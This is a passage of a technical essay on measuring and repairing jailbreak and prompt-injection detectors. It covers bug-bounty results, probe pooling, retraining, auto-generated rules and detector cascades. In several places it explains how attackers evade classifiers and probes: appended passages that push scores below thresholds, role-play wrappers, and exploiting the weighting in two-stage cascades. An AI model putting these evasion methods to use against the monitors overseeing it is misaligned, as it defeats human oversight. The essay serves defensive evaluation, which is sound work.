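- **Queries are not independent.** People change a prompt slightly and send it again, and someone who finds one vulnerability may soon find a relative of it. The true intervals are therefore wider than those in the table. Counting the people who succeeded, out of all who tried, would help.
- **The count of queries depends on the classifier.** It includes only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else. A stricter classifier will pull more users into the count, which lowers its measured rate.
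- **The rules changed.** Before testing the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, stopped charging for queries, and gave people sample questions with marking schemes. It also cut the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions. Free queries and smaller rewards for partial attacks would tend to lower the measured rate, while better guidance and a larger prize would tend to raise it, so we can't tell which way the result moved.

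The rate depends a good deal on which questions the test uses. In the 2025 programme, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than thirty on the easiest, so replacing half the questions could change the rate more than a new classifier does.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but a footnote reports that experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The programme's count of zero therefore didn't show that a universal jailbreak was impossible. Testers also found no universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,736 hours of work, and the cascade's history is a good reason to be cautious about that result.

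### What time to discovery adds

Hours of work are easier to picture than vulnerabilities per thousand queries, and they relate more directly to whether an attacker will give up. Four universal jailbreaks for the original pair of classifiers took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the finders' estimates, while the only one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The average time to success leaves out attackers who failed. Suppose ten people attack a detector. One succeeds after 10 hours, one after 30, and eight give up after 40. The average time to success is 20 hours, but the ten people worked 360 hours in total, or 180 per successful attack. A report should give both figures or, better, a curve showing the share of attackers who had succeeded by each hour.

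The person who found the production system's only vulnerability reported that it took 30 hours. Testing took 1,736 hours in total, and with a single discovery, the 95% confidence interval for the discovery rate runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. The comparison is unfair because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than the only one. They acknowledge that measures like this depend heavily on the amount of testing, so they treat the rate per query as their main result.

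Government testers mostly report time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. If each time comes from a single discovery, and discoveries occur at random, a measured ratio of 40 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. Safeguards very probably improved, but the estimate of 40 is imprecise. The Institute's testers also gain experience and better tools, which would make the real improvement larger than the hours suggest.

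A reported jailbreak time should also specify the domain tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's red-team lead said the same model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Developers put most of their effort into a few subjects, so readers can infer little about other subjects from a result for one of those.

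### One model, several results

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives its monitoring system's recall on examples chosen to be difficult as 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. It gives no confidence interval beside these figures, and no false positive rate, so a reader can't tell how much of the recall comes from a low threshold.

The card is more informative about its automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The best attack completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking switched off, almost the same as the model without a jailbreak, and 10.0% with blocking on. The safeguards therefore stopped about 88% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. Most reports don't separate attempts that the safeguards stopped from attempts that would have failed anyway.

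After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed 0% of the tasks. How much that result means depends partly on the number of tasks and on what other attacks exist. Zero successes in 50 tasks would leave an upper confidence limit of 7% on the attack's success rate, while zero in 1,000 would leave a limit of 0.4%. In the same card, OpenAI says that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expects to find more. The Institute's testers could see which messages the classifiers flagged and read the monitor's reasoning, which ordinary attackers can't do.

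Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, though they acknowledge that they tested only fixed attacks. Their result is consistent with the Institute's findings, but a buyer who saw only the leaderboard would have a much better impression of the model than one who saw only the Institute's findings.

Shorter accounts omit even more detail. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot as of May 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says that one jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. Both accounts show that the safeguards could fail, but neither gives the number of queries or the number of people working, so we can't use them to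 compare these systems with others.

### What a report should contain

A reader can judge a result if the report gives the following.

1. The versions of the model and detector, the threshold, and when the evaluator fixed it.
2. The false positive rate on fresh benign data and on real traffic, with the size of each sample.
3. What the attackers knew, what they saw after each attempt, which methods they used, and their budget.
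4. The number of people and independent runs, and how the queries were spread among them.
5. The harmful requests: how many, in which domain, who chose them, and whether the attackers saw them beforehand.
6. The definition of success, and how often the judge agreed with people on both successes and failures.
7. The success rate of the same attacks with the detector switched off.
8. The share of requests that fell at each of several budgets, with intervals that allow for related attempts.
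9. A separate count of universal attacks, with the definition, the number of questions behind it, and how many of the attacks are variants of one idea.
10. Whether each attack works again in independent trials, which *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports as a rate of its own.
11. The total hours worked, including by people who found nothing, and the time of each discovery.
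12. Any change to the rules, rewards or questions between the systems under comparison.
13. Successes that the main count leaves out, such as those due to software faults or found by people outside the programme.

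## Repairing a detector and testing the repair

When a test finds attacks that evade a detector, the developer usually changes the detector until it catches them. Rerunning those attacks shows only whether the detector now catches them, but attackers will stop using attacks that get caught. After every repair, the evaluator therefore has to develop new attacks against the repaired detector, with at least the budget used to break the previous version.

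Let x_old be the attack that beat the old detector and D_new(x) the score that the repaired detector gives to a text x. Replaying the old attack measures D_new(x_old). An attacker looks for

min D_new(x), subject to H(x) = 1

where H(x) = 1 means, as before, that the model does the harmful task. If the old attack still gets the model to do the task, this minimum can't be higher than D_new(x_old). A replay can therefore show that a repair failed, but it can't show that a repair worked.

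The two measurements can differ a great deal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports both for a system that pushes Mistral-7B, a small open model, towards refusing whenever a probe fires. Attacks optimised against the undefended model succeeded 17.7% of the time without the system and 3.7% with it. The researchers then optimised new attacks, at the same budget, with the refusal mechanism running, and these succeeded against the full system 15.3% of the time. The system therefore cut the success rate of the old attacks by about four-fifths, but the new attacks succeeded almost as often as the old ones had without it.

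The new attacks succeeded by lowering the probe's scores. When the researchers left the refusal mechanism on permanently, so that it no longer depended on the probe, only 2.3% of the new attacks succeeded. That setting is impractical because the model also refused 69% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On another model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, the probe flagged all 100 prompts from the same kind of attack, and 1% succeeded.

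### One repair in detail

The same researchers also attacked a probe on Falcon-Mamba directly. The probe averaged its token scores and flagged a prompt if the mean was above zero. The attacker could read the score of any text and spent 150 rounds searching for a passage that lowered the mean when added to the end of a harmful request. On new harmful requests, the passage lowered the median score from 7.8 to −7.7 and the probe's recall from 1.00 to 0.00. The attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same as with no defence.

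The repair was a different pooling rule, harm-weighted pooling, in which each token's own harm score sets its weight:

S = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where aₜ = exp(β·sₜ) / (exp(β·s₁) + … + exp(β·sₙ))

A larger β concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring tokens. The rule resembles attention pooling, but the probe doesn't have to learn separate weights. In the earlier example, 20 harmful tokens score +4 among benign tokens that score −2. With β = 1, each harmful token counts about 400 times (e⁶) as much as a benign one, so an attacker needs about 16,000 benign tokens to bring the score down to zero, compared with 40 under the mean. The scores in the experiment were much further apart, and the pooled score stayed at 57, far above the threshold of 6, after the researchers added 256 benign sentences.

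Harm-weighted pooling caught the attack that had beaten the mean. It flagged every attacked prompt, and the median score hardly moved (45.7 against 46.0).

But the old pooling rule would also have caught the attack with a better threshold. Benign prompts scored around −24 on average, so a threshold of zero was far too high. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, the mean-pooled probe flagged every attacked prompt too, because the attack had only lowered the score to −7.7. The fall in recall from 1.00 to 0.00 therefore reflects the threshold more than mean pooling. This test was another replay, so it doesn't show that the mean is safe with the new threshold. A longer search, or one that aimed for the lower threshold, might have pushed the score below it.

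The researchers attacked the new pool directly by searching for a passage to add to the end of the request. After 200 rounds, the probe still flagged every prompt, and its median score had not fallen. This is weak evidence of robustness because the search had almost no chance of succeeding. Falcon-Mamba reads from left to right, so text at the end of a prompt can't change the activations at earlier tokens. The harmful tokens keep their high scores whatever comes after them, and the pooling rule gives them nearly all the weight, so even a much longer search would probably have failed.

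A more informative retest would have changed the text before the request or the wording of the request itself. The test misses more than the one kind of attacker listed in the paper, who rewrites the harmful content and so changes the request. Someone who replaces a chemical's name with a code word is still asking for the same thing, and an opening passage can change how the model represents everything after it. The paper reports such a case on a third model, RWKV-6, where a probe flagged every plain harmful request but none of them after the researchers wrapped them in a well-known role-play jailbreak, which nobody had optimised against the probe. Those wrapped requests would make a good next test for harm-weighted pooling.

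The repair may also cause new false alarms. With scores this far apart, the rule behaves almost like taking the maximum, and a longer text has more chances to contain a score high enough to trigger the detector. Google's MultiMax probes, which also rely on maxima, flagged between 8% and 82% of harmless codebases, depending on the version. Before switching to harm-weighted pooling, an operator should measure its false positive rate on long benign prompts.

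### Planning the retest

The Falcon-Mamba case suggests an order of work for any repair.

1. Run the fixed attack set and a fresh benign sample, to check that the repair hasn't made anything else worse.
2. Replay the attack that prompted the repair, along with some close variants. If any succeed, the repair isn't finished.
3. Tell the attackers what has changed, and repeat the original search from scratch on the repaired detector with the same budget.
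4. Add a search that can change things the repair doesn't cover. If the repair deals with text at the end of a prompt, let the attackers write the beginning.
5. Compare what the first success cost before and after the repair, with the threshold set to give the same false positive rate both times.

The first step matters partly because a repair is also a software change. Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding infrastructure can act as jailbreaks even if the classifier is perfect. They therefore recommend testing the whole system end to end. They warn that developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can overfit to a few cases, and they consider regular testing by human attackers essential.

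### Retraining on attacks the detector missed

The most direct repair is to label the successful attacks as harmful and retrain the detector on them. Rahman and Alouani did this in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, after a single optimised passage had evaded all five of their prompt-injection probes. They ran the attack many times from different starting points to produce a varied collection of passages, set some aside for testing, and added the rest at random to the injected prompts in the training data. For comparison, they trained another set of probes on activations they had altered numerically, without any attack text. They tested both repairs only on Phi-3.

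| Probes | Clean prompts flagged by a majority | Attacked prompts flagged by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Trained on altered activations | 81.6% | 1% to 49% |
| Trained on attack passages | 14.8% | 80% to 99% |

The ranges cover ten test passages. Training on real attack text clearly worked better, perhaps because the altered activations didn't resemble anything that text can produce. But this training also raised the false positive rate from 5.7% to 14.8%, so some of the gain may have come from the probes flagging prompts more readily. One of the five probes flagged more than 99% of clean prompts. A fair comparison would reset the thresholds to restore the old false positive rate before remeasuring recall.

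The ten test passages were not used in retraining, but they came from the same search as the passages that were, and that search had targeted the original probes. The test in the table is therefore closer to a replay of the old attack than to a new one. Rahman and Alouani ran a fairer test by attacking the retrained probes directly, and they found it very hard to succeed.

Other retrained detectors have done worse against new attacks. Bailey and colleagues attacked and retrained a probe for more than 70 rounds, and attacks still succeeded. A new search beat Kanwat's retrained classifier on 47 of 50 items. Nasr and colleagues report a similar result for RPO, which uses a protective instruction for the model rather than a detector. The instruction was optimised against a collection of existing attacks, but two different adaptive attacks then succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. Retraining can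 still be worthwhile if each round makes the next successful attack harder to find. Plotting the effort needed for the first success against the number of rounds can show whether this is happening. If the curve has levelled off, that suggests more of the same training won't help.

Two precautions make the results of retraining easier to trust. The first is to split the attack data into training and test sets by attacker instead of by attempt, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on exchanges from people whose work had never been used to train classifiers. The second is to train several copies of both the original and the repaired detector. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points and found that individual copies could differ substantially. If only one copy of each detector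 is compared, a lucky starting point could look like a successful repair.

### More varied harmless examples

A detector that has seen harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, but harmless ones only in plain form, can learn to recognise the template. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a probe on Falcon-Mamba flagged 78% of harmless requests placed in a jailbreak template. After the researchers added harmless requests in templates to the training data, the false positive rate on such requests fell to zero, and the probe still caught every harmful one. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same repair cut this rate from 100% to zero.

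Zamba2-7B combines two kinds of layer, and the researchers trained a probe on each. The extra data repaired one probe completely, but the other still flagged all 100 wrapped harmless requests. They conclude that a template shifts the activations at that point as much as harmful content does, so no linear probe there can separate the two, whatever its training data. A developer who sees no improvement after adding good examples should try reading activations from a different part of the model before collecting more.

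This repair didn't lower the attack success rate, because the probes already flagged every harmful request in these templates. It helps security indirectly, because fewer false alarms let the operator lower the threshold and catch more attacks at the same false positive rate. The researchers describe testing on new prompts, not new templates, and the probe could behave differently on a template it has never seen. For example, the probe on RWKV-6 flagged every harmful request in the templates used for this test, but it had missed all of them under the role-play jailbreak. An evaluator should therefore keep some whole templates out of the training data.

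Kramár and colleagues used harmless examples chosen to look suspicious. Some were security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened. Others were long conversations that seem to build towards an attack but never reach one. They conclude that a probe needs both varied training data and a suitable design to handle the range of traffic it receives in deployment.

### Writing a rule for each miss

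An operator may not want to retrain a model every time an attack gets through. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects AI agents and writes new detection rules by itself. The system starts with 24 rules, some simple scripts and others instructions to a language model. When an attack gets past them, a language model drafts a new rule. An automatic check then runs the draft on known attacks and harmless material, and sends it back for revision if it misses too many of the attacks or flags too much of the harmless material.

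The researchers tested this on new prompt injections hidden in files, search results and web pages. In one, a file lists a company's real security contact and then, in a later field, an address that the attacker controls. With the original rules, attacks succeeded against three agents 77% to 79.5% of the time. The system used the attacks it had missed to write four new rules, including one that looks for contradictions like the one in that file, and the success rate fell to about 39%.

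Liang and colleagues measured that drop on the same benchmark that had supplied the misses. The result shows that four general rules can cover many attacks, which is better than memorising each one, though nearly two in five attacks on the benchmark still succeeded. It doesn't show how well the rules would work against attacks written later by someone who knew about them.

Some of the system's settings are worth including in a retest. The system shortens any input over about a million bytes by keeping only the beginning and the end, so the position test should cover the middle of very long files. If a check fails or takes too long, the system lets the material through. It also writes rules at most ten times a day, at least an hour apart, to prevent attackers from running up the operator's bill by flooding it with new attacks. That limit is sensible, but an attacker who finds more than ten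 effective new attacks a day could stay ahead of the system.

### Giving the detector different evidence

A detector can also be repaired by giving it more input, which retraining and new rules don't do. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues adopted this repair after attackers disguised answers and scattered requests across long prompts. The scattered requests often became visible once the model began to answer, because it reassembled the pieces in forms that resembled ciphers the classifier could already recognize. The existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges without special training.

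Anthropic tested this repair properly, by paying people to attack the new system, who found vulnerabilities at less than half the previous rate. Even if the difference isn't luck, reading the prompt may not explain all of it. The old system's answer classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, and the two systems protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues don't think this second difference matters much. Running the larger model on answers alone would have shown how much the prompt contributed. An exchange classifier also has no access to anything outside the conversation, so an attacker might still split a task across several accounts.

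A more unusual repair changes what the detector measures. MTK, the detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compares each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it ranks the reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, and records the ranks of the nearest benign ones. The idea is that an ordinary prompt stays close to benign prompts at every layer, while a jailbreak starts near malicious prompts and moves towards benign ones in later layers. A second program, trained only on benign prompts, flags any unusual sequence of ranks.

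A ranking has no useful gradient, so the attackers in the paper's adaptive test couldn't optimise against MTK's score directly. They used three substitutes for it, such as pulling the attack's activations towards those of benign prompts, and tried each with nine weightings. MTK's recall on Llama-2 averaged 85% across these 27 settings. The paper multiplies the attack's success rate by the share of attacks missed to estimate how often an attack both works and goes unflagged. This estimate was at most 19% for MTK, compared with an average of 74% when the researchers attacked earlier detectors.

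These figures make MTK look stronger than the test justifies. In seven of the 27 settings, the attack worked no more than 5% of the time, and MTK's recall was 100%. Average recall in the other 20 is 80%. An attacker would also choose the setting that works best for them, not an average one. Multiplying the two rates assumes that working attacks are as easy to catch as failed ones, so the 19% could be wrong in either direction. In one setting recall fell to 29%, but only 21% of the attacks there worked.

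The comparison with earlier detectors is also uneven, because the attackers could optimise directly against those. MTK's resistance to gradients resembles that of the image defences Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, most of which had only made the gradient useless. A fairer test would be a search that needs only a score or a verdict, since it doesn't use gradients. There is already some reason to doubt MTK, because it caught only 17% of published jailbreaks on Llama-3 when Tehabsim and colleagues held false positives to 1%.

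### Adding a second detector

Two detectors that make different mistakes can each catch attacks that the other misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier gave less similar scores to jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers.

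These comparisons used recorded jailbreaks, and the weight of each detector was tuned on the same test set. Nobody had adapted an attack to the combination. The results show that a probe and a text classifier miss different recorded attacks, which is a reason to combine them and then test the combination against attacks adapted to it.

Running two detectors on everything is expensive, so most designs use a cascade, in which a cheap detector reads all traffic and passes some of it to a better one. In Anthropic's production system, a probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. For those exchanges, the system computes

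S = 0.55 · S_probe + 0.45 · S_classifier

and refuses if S is too high. In a trial on a month of real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about 1% of what the probe escalated. Because a false alarm from the probe usually costs only a second check, its threshold can be much lower than if it refused requests alone. The whole system needs 3.5% as much computation as the original pair of classifiers.

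The design gives an attacker two ways through. An exchange that the probe doesn't escalate never reaches the text classifier, so the recall of the whole system is

recall = (share of attacks escalated) × (share of those refused)

An attack can get past a two-stage detector in two ways. One is to keep the probe from escalating it, so that the second stage never checks it. If the probe escalates 98% of attacks and the second stage refuses 95% of those, recall is 93%. The other way is to fool one detector badly enough to outweigh the other in the second stage's combined score. Suppose the probe has a weight of 0.55, the text classifier has a weight of 0.45, and the threshold is 0. If the probe gives an attack +3 and the classifier gives it −4, the weighted score is −0.15, and the attack gets through even though the probe scored it as harmful. Refusing whenever either score is above the threshold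 would stop this attack, but it would also refuse more legitimate users. A retest should try both routes separately.

Google's cascade uses a different rule. It accepts the probe's classification when the probe's score is very high or very low, and uses Gemini only when the score is in between.

| Probe score | Anthropic's system | Google's cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Allow | Allow |
| Middling | Consult the text classifier and combine the scores | Follow Gemini's verdict |
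| High | Consult the text classifier and combine the scores | Flag |

Kramár and colleagues report that consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini alone. A cascade of the two could beat Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Consulting Gemini more often eventually made the results worse. The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the options compared, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

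They write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". One reason is the design of the cascade. The probe missed 42.5% of requests disguised as stories, about twice as many as Gemini did, and if a story lowers the probe's score to the bottom of its range, the cascade never sends the request to Gemini. An evaluator can measure this by counting how many of the probe's misses fall in the range that the cascade sends to Gemini. If few do, the operator should extend the lower end of that range and accept the extra cost.

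### Does stacking detectors help?

Nasr and colleagues argue that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can adapt to a stack too, and a defence that fails against any adaptive attack isn't robust. Companies that deploy detectors reply that each extra layer makes an attack take more effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that no defence is perfectly robust, and measure progress by how rarely attackers find a serious vulnerability.

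How much a second layer adds depends mostly on how the attacker searches. Suppose each of two detectors misses one working attack in 20. If their misses are independent, both miss one in 400, and an attacker who tries variants at random needs 400 attempts on average instead of 20. If the second detector misses half of what the first misses, the attacker needs only 40. An attacker who can see both scores can instead lower one and then the other, so the second detector adds to the attacker's work rather than multiplying it. Rahman and Alouani's single passage, which evaded five probes together, shows how little work is added when the detectors are alike and the attacker has full access.

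Stacking detectors also raises the false positive rate. Two detectors that each flag a different 0.5% of benign traffic flag 1% between them, so a fair comparison is with a single detector whose threshold is lowered until it also flags 1%. That detector may catch as many attacks as the pair. Anthropic's comparisons on its recorded jailbreaks were fair in this sense because they held the total false positive rate fixed.

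Nasr and colleagues are right that stacking doesn't change the kind of claim a developer can make. A stack of three detectors still has to be tested with a new attack on the whole system, and an attacker with enough access and time will probably defeat it. But the deployers have the better argument when the model is closed, users see no scores, and users who set off flags lose their accounts, because an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts can be caught on any of them. Most of that advantage disappears with an open model, which anyone can copy and attack in private.

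The cost argument no longer applies once someone posts a jailbreak online for others to copy. Speed then matters more than generality. A narrow rule that blocks the copied version within an hour is useful even if a skilled attacker gets around it the same day. The operator can test such a rule by replaying the published attack, but showing that the detector has become harder to beat still requires a new search for attacks.
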